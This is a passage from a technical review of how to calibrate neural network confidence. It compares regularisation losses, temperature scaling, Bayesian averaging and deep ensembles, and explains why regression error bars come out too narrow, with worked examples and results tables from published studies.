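They also work out when this can help. Consider two neighbours for which the network predicts the same class, and suppose that smoothing replaces their confidences with the average. The expected squared calibration error of the pair falls only if

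(a_1 − a_2)² < E[(e_1 − e_2)²]

where a is the true probability that the answer is right, e is the confidence minus a, and the average E is over repeated training runs. Smoothing therefore helps when neighbours are about equally likely to be right but have different errors. It can't remove an error that they share. If both are overconfident by 10 points, their average is too. General overconfidence is exactly this kind of error, and a temperature can correct much of it.

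Their experiments support this. Before temperature scaling, ECE was the measure on which the method compared worst with other changes to training. After temperature scaling, the method had the lowest cross-entropy of all the training methods in seven of eight image and tabular settings. On text, the gains over ordinary training were smaller, and other methods did better.

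## Does changing the loss function or the regularisation help?

Temperature scaling lowers confidence after training. Researchers have also changed the training itself so that confidence doesn't rise as far. Almost all of these changes have a strength setting, and the right setting depends on how accurate the network will be on new cases. Researchers can't measure that accuracy on the training set, so they still need held-out data to choose the setting.

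### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the squared length of the weight vector to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²

If a two-class network has a single weight w and gets every training example right with a logit difference of w, training without the penalty λw²/2 makes w grow indefinitely. With the penalty, w stops growing when the slopes of the cross-entropy loss and the penalty cancel, at 1/(1 + e^w) = λw. Confidence is then 0.995 for λ = 0.001, 0.97 for λ = 0.01 and 0.84 for λ = 0.1.

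That equation does not include accuracy on new cases. A value of λ that happens to calibrate one network may leave another overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the best value for calibration need not be the best for accuracy.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the probability away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

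smoothed label for class k = (1 − ε) × original label + ε/K

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The table shows the loss on one example when the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally:

| Probability of the true class | Ordinary loss | Loss with smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
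| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.82 |

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of the true class approaches 1. The smoothed loss is lowest at 0.91, where the true class's logit is about 4.5 above the others, so widening that gap further would raise the loss.

Suppose the network reaches this minimum and has the same 91% confidence on new images. It is calibrated only if its accuracy is also 91%. If it gets 98 of 100 images right, it is underconfident by 7 points. If it gets 80 right, it is still overconfident by 11 points.

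Label smoothing trains a network towards the wrong probabilities, and more data doesn't correct this. If the true probability of a class is a, the expected smoothed loss is lowest when the network predicts (1 − ε)a + ε/K, where ε is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes. With ε = 0.1 and K = 10, the best prediction for a class with a true probability of 0.98 is 0.892. Label smoothing therefore improves calibration only when overfitting pushes the predictions in the opposite direction.

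Experiments show both outcomes. On a two-class image task, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.2% with ordinary training and 9.2% with label smoothing. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, which was 3.4% for the smoothed network, so most of the 9.2% must be underconfidence. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) found that the best ε was 0.01 for photographed house numbers, where accuracy was 95%. For CIFAR-100, where accuracy was about 64%, the best ε was 0.09, the largest value in that comparison. On CIFAR-10, the best ε fell as they added training images.

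### The entropy penalty

Entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probability. It is zero when one class gets everything and highest when all classes are equal. Some researchers, as Gawlikowski and colleagues describe, add the negative entropy to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − β × H(p), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

This penalty is hard to tune. With ten classes, the loss on a training example is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 0.9996 if β = 0.1, so the penalty barely restrains the network. If β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.90.

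*FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) lists results for a 50-layer ResNet. The entropy penalty lowered the ECE from 5.9% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, but only from 13.6% to 12.3% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling brought the CIFAR-100 figure down to 2.9%.

### Focal loss

Focal loss came from object detection, where easy background examples swamp the rare objects. It multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes surer of the true class:

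focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Here p is the probability of the true class, and γ sets the strength. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, proposed it as a cure for overconfidence. They proved that its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

| Probability of the true class | Multiplier, γ = 1 | Multiplier, γ = 3 |
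|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.004 |

With focal loss, examples that the network already gets right with high confidence hardly affect the weights. The loss on a training example is still lowest when the correct class has a probability of 1, so focal loss slows the growth of the logits but sets no limit on it. Mukhoti and colleagues also proved that focal loss is an upper bound on a loss with an entropy penalty of strength γ, so it is related to the previous method.

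One proposed explanation for the overconfidence is weight growth. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the test loss rose after the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, entirely because of the misclassified images. The weights in the last layer were at first smaller than those in three networks trained with focal loss, but became larger than them between epochs 150 and 250, just as the network became miscalibrated. This timing is consistent with the explanation, but four networks are too few to establish the cause. Stopping the cross-entropy network early, at its lowest validation ECE, improved its calibration but made it much less accurate.

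Horowitz and Gal recently compared cross-entropy with focal loss for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ECE was 5.9% with cross-entropy and 2.7% with focal loss. After temperature scaling, the order reversed, with 1.6% for cross-entropy and 2.1% for focal loss, but this difference is too small to matter much.

Focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule, which becomes a problem when a network isn't overfitting. If the true probability in a two-class problem is 0.8, the expected loss is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.69 for γ = 1 and 0.59 for γ = 3. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022), Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues warn that focal loss alone can leave a network underconfident. This probably happened in Horowitz and Gal's tests on Covertype, a table of forest data, where cross-entropy gave an ECE of 1.1% and focal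 loss 14.3%.

### Penalising calibration error directly

Adding the ECE itself to the loss is difficult because its bin assignments provide no gradient. A small change in confidence usually leaves a prediction in the same bin.

The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which Aviral Kumar, Sunita Sarawagi and Ujjwal Jain proposed in 2018, compares predictions in pairs instead:

MMCE² = (1/n²) × Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) k(c_i, c_j)

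Here c is the confidence, r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k increases as the two confidences get closer. If a group of similar predictions is overconfident, most of the products are positive and the penalty rises.

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, kept the bins but blurred their edges. Each prediction belongs partly to every bin, with shares given by a softmax over −(c − ξ_j)²/T, where ξ_j is the centre of bin j and T sets the amount of blur. They also developed a penalty that sorts predictions by whether they are right and whether they are certain:

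penalty = log(1 + (right but uncertain + wrong but certain) / (right and certain + wrong and uncertain))

Karandikar and colleagues used penalties whose terms are smooth counts. On CIFAR-100, these penalties reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 82% compared with cross-entropy, and by 70% compared with cross-entropy followed by rescaling. Accuracy fell by 0.7% in relative terms.

Later results are less impressive. Horowitz and Gal tested the certainty penalty on a WideResNet and found that the ECE fell from 8.2% to 7.0% on CIFAR-100 but rose slightly on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, the test cross-entropy was 2% to 4% higher than with ordinary training. They used smaller batches and tuned every method on validation cross-entropy, so their experiment isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the original gains depend on the tuning.

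All penalties of this kind work less well when the network has memorised its training data. Patra and colleagues penalise the difference between average confidence and average accuracy in each batch of training examples. Once the network classifies the whole batch correctly, accuracy is 1, and the penalty pushes confidence towards 1. They combine the penalty with focal loss, which lowers confidence. Karandikar and colleagues needed a modified training procedure for networks that had memorised their training data.

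### Does regularisation destroy information that calibration needs?

Wang and colleagues objected in 2021 that regularisation may improve a network's calibration but make the network harder to calibrate further. For example, if ordinary training gives an easy image a logit difference of 8 and a hard one a difference of 3, both confidences are too high, but a temperature of 2.5 changes them to 0.96 and 0.77. If label smoothing has pulled both differences to about 4.5, no temperature can give the two images clearly different confidences.

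They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on the 20 Newsgroups texts. These are the ECEs before and after temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Penalty on logit size | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.0% → 0.7% | 1.8% → 1.4% | 1.9% → 1.2% | 1.0% → 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% → 1.0% | 2.7% → 2.5% | 2.9% → 2.7% | 3.0% → 1.4% |
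| CIFAR-100 | 19.5% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 1.4% | 8.1% → 3.9% | 2.3% → 2.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.8% → 3.1% | 5.9% → 5.2% | 13.3% → 2.7% | 3.8% → 3.8% |

Cross-entropy started worst on every dataset and finished best, or tied for best, on all three image datasets. Wang and colleagues also compared training images that the network had learned early with those it had learned late. The images' largest logits covered a wide range under cross-entropy, but under label smoothing the range was narrow and the two groups overlapped.

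The comparison is not quite fair to the regularised networks. Wang and colleagues chose each method's strength by its ECE on the test data before temperature scaling, which favours strong regularisation. On 20 Newsgroups, the focal loss setting they chose cut accuracy from 73% to 59%. Someone who planned to apply temperature scaling afterwards would choose a weaker setting.

ECE is also a poor test of lost information, because it doesn't measure refinement. When Wang and colleagues used histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, the label-smoothed network's ECE on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.9%, close to the 0.7% for cross-entropy. Much of the error left after temperature scaling was therefore in the shape of the calibration curve, which a more flexible method could correct.

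Test cross-entropy is a better measure. Horowitz and Gal report it after temperature scaling:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | MMCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.186 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.158 | 0.183 | 0.157 | 0.178 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.807 | 0.837 | 0.768 | 0.831 |
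| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.442 | 1.456 | 1.495 | 1.461 |
| Covertype | 0.248 | 0.259 | 0.293 | 0.246 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.707 | 0.697 |

The objection holds for label smoothing on images. The loss was higher than with ordinary training in all five cases, even on CIFAR-10, where label smoothing made both networks slightly more accurate. On 20 Newsgroups, the loss was much lower, mainly because accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. The objection applies much less to focal loss, which was at least as good as cross-entropy on all four CIFAR networks and clearly better on one.

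*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the finding to most methods of estimating confidence. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered the ranking score on ordinary CIFAR-100 by a negligible 0.04 points with a ResNet, but by 2.3 points with a small vision transformer.

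A regularised network can still benefit from correction after training. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* reports that its input-dependent temperature lowered the ECE of networks trained with label smoothing, focal loss or MMCE. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, the method alone gave an ECE of 0.5%, compared with 5.6% for ordinary training and 6.3% and 10.8% for two recent training losses.

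### Correcting each example in its own direction

A fixed penalty lowers confidence on every example, even where it was already too low. This matters more now because, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), modern networks are often better calibrated from the start than the ones these methods were developed for. *Selective Learning* (2024) describes a conflict within the loss, where one term raises confidence on an example while another lowers it, and proposes regularising hard examples more than easy ones.

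Margin-based label smoothing, from 2022, penalises only logit differences above a limit m:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ_k max(0, largest logit − z_k − m)

With ten classes and m = 6, a network can reach a confidence of about 0.98 without penalty if no logit is more than 6 below the largest. The penalty doesn't depend on confidence alone, though. If two logits are 7 and the other eight are 0, the confidence is only about 0.5, but the loss still penalises the eight low logits.

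Bahavan and colleagues go further and adjust the smoothing up or down for each example. They add up the absolute values of the features that enter the last layer, a sum that tends to be high for clear images and low for poor ones, and express it as a number of standard deviations from its recent average, s. A small extra network decides whether the example is overconfident (d = 1) or underconfident (d = −1). The smoothing is then

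ε_i = 2ε × σ(β × d × s)

With ε = 0.05, β = 4 and s = 0.5, the smoothing rises to 0.088 for an overconfident example and falls to 0.012 for an underconfident one. These are the ECEs for a 50-layer ResNet:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.85% | 13.59% | 3.73% |
| Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | 3.68% | 2.93% | 1.63% |
| Label smoothing | 3.59% | 5.42% | 2.56% |
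| Label smoothing, adjusted per example | 1.29% | 4.29% | 1.77% |
| Margin-based smoothing | 1.21% | 5.00% | 1.45% |
| Margin-based smoothing, adjusted per example | 1.12% | 4.42% | 1.22% |

The adjustment improved both kinds of smoothing, but its advantage over temperature scaling is doubtful. Temperature scaling was clearly better on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the best calibration error of 1.12% rose to 3.20% when measured with bins of equal size, compared with 3.67% for temperature scaling. The temperature-scaling figures also come from an earlier paper and are high for CIFAR-10, where Horowitz and Gal reached 0.6% with the same type of network.

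The method may be more useful when fine-tuning on small datasets. On photographs of aircraft models, a vision transformer's ECE was 25.6% with cross-entropy, 20.5% with label smoothing and 12.4% with the adjusted version, which is still a large error. These figures come from a single run, with no comparison to temperature scaling.

### Training for better ranking

Other losses are designed to improve refinement rather than calibration. In *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed a loss that compares pairs of training examples. They recorded the share of training passes in which the network got each example right. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is zero only when the network's confidence on the first example is at least 0.3 higher than on the second.

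For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, this loss reduced the ECE from 4.5% to 1.2%. A measure of how many errors remain as one discards the least confident answers also fell by a third. But Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found almost no benefit from the loss on CIFAR-100.

Their own method has two stages. They first train the network so that images of the same class get similar features and images of different classes get dissimilar ones. Then they freeze the features and train only a last layer, using a calibration method of their choice. On CIFAR-100, adding this method to temperature scaling raised accuracy from 73.9% to 76.1% and lowered the ECE from 8.0% to 6.6%. The comparison is hard to trust, because temperature scaling had raised the ordinary network's ECE from 6.0% to 8.0%. A well-fitted temperature shouldn't do that unless the calibration images differ from the test images. The first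 stage also takes 1,000 epochs.

The neighbourhood smoothing that Horowitz and Gal proposed has better evidence, because they applied the same temperature scaling to every method and the scaling worked properly. Compared with ordinary training plus temperature scaling, the smoothing lowered test cross-entropy by 6% to 9% on three of the four CIFAR networks, by less than 1% on the fourth, and by 2% on Tiny-ImageNet. It increased training time on CIFAR by less than 1%. Linking each image to random others instead of its nearest neighbours gave worse results in all three tests, so the benefit doesn't come from smoothing alone.

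## Does averaging over many networks correct the error estimate?

When data are scarce, many settings of the weights fit the training set about equally well. For the linear classifiers that Clarté and colleagues studied, the exact Bayesian average over all plausible settings was perfectly calibrated. Nobody can compute the exact average for a deep network, and the approximations can leave the confidence too high or too low.

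### What a Bayesian network averages

Suppose a coin comes up heads in its first three tosses. The best-fitting probability of heads is 1, which implies that tails will never occur. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand, averaging over them, with more weight on those that fit the tosses better, gives 0.8. After 300 heads in 300 tosses, the average is 0.997, so the correction becomes very small when there is plenty of data.

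For a network with weights w, the same calculation is

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) × p(w)

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

The first line gives the posterior, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is after training. It multiplies the likelihood, the probability the network assigns to the training labels, by the prior, which is usually a bell curve centered at zero. The second line averages the predictions over the posterior.

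Ordinary training with weight decay searches for the weights at the peak of this same posterior, because the posterior's negative logarithm is the total cross-entropy plus a penalty on squared weights. An ordinary network and a Bayesian one can therefore make the same assumptions and differ only in whether they predict with the weights at the peak or average predictions over the whole posterior.

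The average can be calibrated even if the individual networks are not. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found CIFAR-10 test images for which some sampled networks gave the true class a probability near 1 and others near 0. Averaging these very confident predictions produced a less confident one.

### The approximations and what they leave out

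The closest approximation is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and records its position, a set of network weights, at intervals. Given unlimited time, the recorded weights follow the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC for a 20-layer ResNet on 512 specialised chips. Their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, so HMC is useful only for research.

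A deep ensemble takes far less computation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It trains the same network several times from different random starts and averages their predicted probabilities equally. The networks end up near different peaks of the posterior, but the ensemble leaves out the plausible network weights around each peak and ignores how probable each peak is. The networks may also differ less than the data allow. Still, Izmailov and colleagues found that the ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference, which fits a bell curve to the posterior.

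Test-time dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If it stays on at test time, each pass through the network gives a slightly different answer, and the method averages these answers. All these variants share one set of trained weights, so the average leaves out entirely different solutions. The dropout rate also stays the same however many examples the network has seen, unless someone retunes it, whereas a true posterior narrows as data accumulate.

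The Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around the weights of a trained network. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change would raise the loss steeply and wide where the loss is flat. It misses all solutions outside this one region. It also needs a table of how each pair of weights varies together, which has 10¹² entries for a million weights. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, compare three ways of shrinking the table:

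- The diagonal version keeps only the width for each weight and drops all the correlations.
- The Kronecker-factored version describes each layer with two smaller tables and drops the correlations between layers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two tables have 2 million entries.
- The last-layer version treats the weights of all earlier layers as certain.

A model with two weights shows how much the diagonal version can lose. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in its only training example both inputs are 1. This example nearly fixes the sum of the weights but leaves their difference open. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the predictions have these variances:

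| Inputs | Exact posterior | Diagonal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (the training example) | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1 and −1 | 2.000 | 0.020 |

The diagonal version doubles the uncertainty at the training example and removes 99% of it where the data provide no information.

### Averaging can't raise confidence

Let c be the class that the averaged prediction of K networks chooses. Then

confidence of the average = (1/K) × Σ_k p_k(c)

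≤ (1/K) × Σ_k max_j p_k(j) = average confidence of the members

The inequality holds because no member gives c a higher probability than it gives its own top class. The two sides are equal only if c is a top class of every member, so averaging lowers confidence when members disagree about the top class. For example, if two networks give "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a third gives "wolf" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, their average confidence is 0.8, but the averaged prediction gives "dog" only 0.67.

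Averaging the predictions of many networks usually makes the answers less confident and more accurate. Both effects reduce overconfidence, but if the individual networks are already calibrated, these effects make the average underconfident.

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. Suppose two calibrated networks use independent clues, the two classes are equally common, and both networks give "dog" a probability of 0.8. Two independent clues are stronger evidence than one, so together they justify a probability of about 0.94, but the average is still 0.8. Real networks trained on the same data share many of their errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than in this example, though it usually still adds some.

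Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, put a size on the effect for two classes. They subtract the Brier score that a network's own probabilities imply from its actual Brier score. The difference is positive for an overconfident network, negative for an underconfident one, and zero for a calibrated one. For K equally weighted networks,

score of the average = average score − (1/K²) × Σ_i Σ_j E[(p_i − p_j)²]

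The last term grows with the disagreement between members. If all the members are calibrated and any two of them differ, the average is underconfident by this measure. If the members are overconfident, averaging may correct this fully, too little or too much, because nothing in the procedure matches the size of the correction to the amount of overconfidence.

### Ensembles trained on small datasets

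Rahaman and Thiery tested this with 30 networks per ensemble and very few training images. They used mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and tends to make networks less confident. They compared a single network, the plain average of all 30, and an average followed by temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Labelled images | Accuracy, one network → 30 | ECE, one network | ECE, average | ECE, average then calibrate |
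|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 66.5% → 70.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 46.8% → 55.3% | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Retina scans (diabetic eye disease) | 5,000 | 61.3% → 64.4% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 1,000 | 78.7% → 80.9% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 500 | 89.3% → 90.5% | 6.4% | 8.4% | 2.1% |

(Rahaman and Thiery's description of the set-up gives 5,000 images for Imagenette, but their results give 1,000.)

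Averaging improved accuracy but worsened the ECE on every dataset. Rahaman and Thiery write that calibrating a standard ensemble after averaging can halve its ECE. Calibration cut the ECE by more than half on four of the five datasets and by about 40% on the retina scans. Even then, the retina ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, although it was more accurate.

Calibration depends on how temperature scaling is combined with averaging. When Rahaman and Thiery fitted a separate temperature to each network before averaging, the individual networks were close to calibrated but their average was underconfident, as the inequality would suggest. Fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction worked much better. Fitting one shared temperature to all the members, using the loss of their average, also worked much better, and left the members slightly overconfident and the average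 nearly calibrated. Replacing the mean with a median, or dropping outlying members, gave no consistent improvement.

The best temperature in these experiments was always below 1, so it raised confidence. Forbidding temperatures below 1, a precaution for small calibration sets, would have prevented this correction.

The calibration sets had only 50 images for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, 300 for CIFAR-100 and 500 for the retina scans, all taken from the labelled images in the table, so results varied a lot with the choice of images. On CIFAR-10, the ECE after calibration was 4.9% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points in one experiment, and 3.3% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points in another that seems to have used the same settings. Fitting the temperature on the training images would have left these examples free for training, but it didn't work.

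Much of the harm from plain averaging here probably comes from mixup. A single network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images had an ECE of 20.7% with ordinary augmentation and 7.0% with mixup, so averaging would have had far more overconfidence to remove in networks trained without mixup. The problem also occurs outside deep ensembles and small datasets. With mixup and the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging 20 networks sampled by test-time dropout raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%.

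### Do better Bayesian averages predict better?

If the prior and the likelihood are right, the Bayesian average gives expected predictions at least as good as any other use of the data. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that in practice the average predicted worse than one ordinarily trained network. They sampled weights with noisy gradient steps for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a text network that classified film reviews.

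Sharpening the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with T below 1, improved the average. This temperature changes the distribution of the weights, not the scale of the logits. Setting T to 0.1 is like counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior to match. For the ResNet, accuracy and cross-entropy were much better at temperatures below 0.1, and even at 0.0001 the average beat the single network. Sharpening also improved the ResNet's ECE. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

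Wenzel and colleagues then looked for the cause. Their sampling method seemed accurate enough, since on synthetic data that fitted the model exactly, it matched HMC and needed no sharpening. The prior looked more suspicious, because a typical network drawn from it put most CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes. But making the prior wider or narrower didn't remove the effect.

They also varied the number of training examples, with conflicting results. On CIFAR-10, the unsharpened average got worse slowly as they removed images, while the cross-entropy of ordinary training rose steeply. On the film reviews, the average got worse faster than ordinary training did. The prior has more influence when there are few examples, so scarce data can make averaging more valuable but also make a bad prior more damaging.

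Izmailov and colleagues attributed the benefit of sharpening to data augmentation. They ran HMC without augmentation and found that the unsharpened average beat both single networks and deep ensembles in accuracy and cross-entropy on film reviews and both CIFAR datasets. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the benefit of sharpening disappeared. The calibration result was less impressive. Single networks had the worst ECE, but HMC was only about as good as the averages that require less computation.

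Augmentation matters because the network sees many altered copies of each image, while the usual likelihood counts the image only once. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), this undercounts the data and makes the posterior too broad, which sharpening compensates for. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) derives a similar result in simplified settings.

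However, augmentation can't be the only cause. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models that treat augmentation properly, and sharpening still helped. Wenzel and colleagues' text network also had an ordinary likelihood, uncomplicated by augmentation. The two teams used different priors on that task, with a variance of 1 in the first study and 1/40 in the second, which may partly explain their disagreement.

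Other papers attribute the problem to the likelihood. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) points to how benchmark datasets are curated. Suppose three people label each image and the dataset keeps only the images on which all three agree. If each person picks a class with probability p, all three pick it with probability p³, so the label should count as three labels. The usual likelihood counts it once, and sharpening with T = 1/3 restores the other two. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) similarly argues that common priors assume too much data noise for benchmarks with clean labels. Relabelling a CIFAR-10 image would rarely change its label, and a sharpened posterior can reflect that better.

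These explanations are compatible. Noci (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, showed that curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the cold posterior effect alone, and doesn't expect a simple fix. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a wrong prior or likelihood isn't enough to cause the effect, because sharpening the posterior helps only when the Bayesian average underfits. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) still described the effect as not fully explained.

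Averaging can still be a good idea despite the dispute, since a suitably sharpened average beat a single network even in the original experiments. The dispute does show that the theoretical guarantee helps little in practice when the prior and likelihood are chosen mostly for convenience. Tuning T on held-out data may give good predictions, but the confidence then depends on that data, much as it does with temperature scaling.

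### Changing only what the data leave open

The approximations that need less computation also underfit, even when the assumptions are sound. Miani and colleagues trace this to bell curves that spread in the wrong directions. In the two-weight example, the diagonal version varies each weight separately, so it also varies their sum, which the training example has nearly fixed.

One proposed method changes the weights only in directions that leave the predictions on the training data unchanged. In the example, it adds some amount to one weight and subtracts the same amount from the other. The variance is then 0 at the training example and 2 for inputs of 1 and −1, almost the same as for the exact posterior.

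For a deep network, they approximate the outputs as linear functions of the weights near the trained solution. If J is the table of how strongly each training output responds to each weight, the allowed changes v are those with

J v = 0

When there are more weights than training outputs, some changes to the weights always leave the training predictions unchanged. Finding these changes directly would require inverting a matrix with one row for each output of each training example, which means 500,000 rows for CIFAR-10. Miani and colleagues instead divide the training set into batches. They start with a random change to the weights, remove the part that would alter the predictions on the first batch, do the same for the next batch, and cycle through the batches repeatedly. The result converges to a change that preserves all the training predictions. Sampling one network takes about as much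 computation as training for one epoch per cycle, and the method has worked on vision transformers with 28 million weights.

Miani and colleagues' method treats the trained network's predictions on the training data as fixed. That is reasonable for clean labels, which they designed it for, but with noisy labels it would also preserve any noise the network has memorised.

The method also does little to reduce overconfidence on ordinary test images, at least with the prior width used so far. On CIFAR-10, a single trained network had an average confidence of 95.2% and an accuracy of 89.4%. Averaging over the allowed changes left both figures the same, so the overconfidence remained at 5.8 points. The last-layer Laplace approximation reduced it only to 5.0 points, and the diagonal version increased it to 6.2 and lowered accuracy by two points. A wider prior would have changed the predictions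 more. The method is attractive mainly because its uncertainty can grow on inputs unlike the training data.

VIKING, a 2025 method, builds on the same projection but learns how much to vary the weights. It outperformed IVON, a leading diagonal method, while using the same amount of memory, but was notably slower.

### Compared with one calibrated network

Temperature scaling costs almost nothing once a network is trained, so the extra networks have to offer something that it can't. Rahaman and Thiery's results on the full CIFAR-100 training set, without mixup, allow a direct comparison:

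| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| One network, calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Ensemble of calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble, calibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The single calibrated network has the lowest ECE, although Rahaman and Thiery call the last method the best. The ensemble's advantage is in accuracy and refinement. It made 26% fewer errors, and its cross-entropy after calibration was 28% lower. For a physician who reviews the least confident answers, these gains probably matter more than a difference of about one point in ECE.

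Even without mixup, averaging lowered confidence too far for some answers, although it reduced the ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%. The single networks' average confidence was at most 80.6% (their accuracy of 70.8% plus their ECE of 9.8%), and averaging can't raise it. The plain ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, so it was overconfident by at most 2.2 points on average. Its ECE can only be 5.9% if some of its answers were underconfident, and these must account for at least 1.8 points of the ECE.

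An ensemble of 30 networks takes 30 times as much training, storage and computation per prediction as one network. Test-time dropout avoids the extra training and storage but still needs many passes per prediction. The extra training matters least when data are scarce. One epoch for 30 networks on 1,000 images processes 30,000 images, while one epoch for a single network on the full CIFAR-10 training set processes 50,000. Much smaller ensembles may also be enough. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the Brier score after calibration was 0.415 with four networks and 0.406 with fifteen.

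## Why are error bars on numerical predictions too narrow, and what widens them?

A network that predicts a number, such as a house price or the energy of a molecule, can also provide an error bar. For each input x, it usually outputs a mean μ(x), which is the prediction, and a variance σ²(x), which is the expected squared error. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of the true values should lie within 1.96σ of the mean. The actual share is often lower because the network learns the variance from its training errors, which overfitting makes smaller than its errors on new data.

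### The variance matches the training errors

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the bell curve. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The first term decreases as the error bars narrow, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted variance. For a group of inputs that share one variance, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the group's average squared training error.

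In the earlier linear regression with 100 examples and 50 parameters, the average squared error was 0.5 on the training set and 1.5 on new outcomes, a gap that Efron's optimism formula predicts. A variance fitted to the training errors would be 0.5, so the 95% interval would extend 1.96 × √0.5 = 1.39 on each side of the prediction. New errors have a standard deviation of √1.5 = 1.22. The interval therefore reaches only 1.13 standard deviations and covers about 74% of new outcomes. The same calculation for other training set sizes gives:

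| Training examples | Variance of training errors | Variance of new errors | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 74% |
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 94% |

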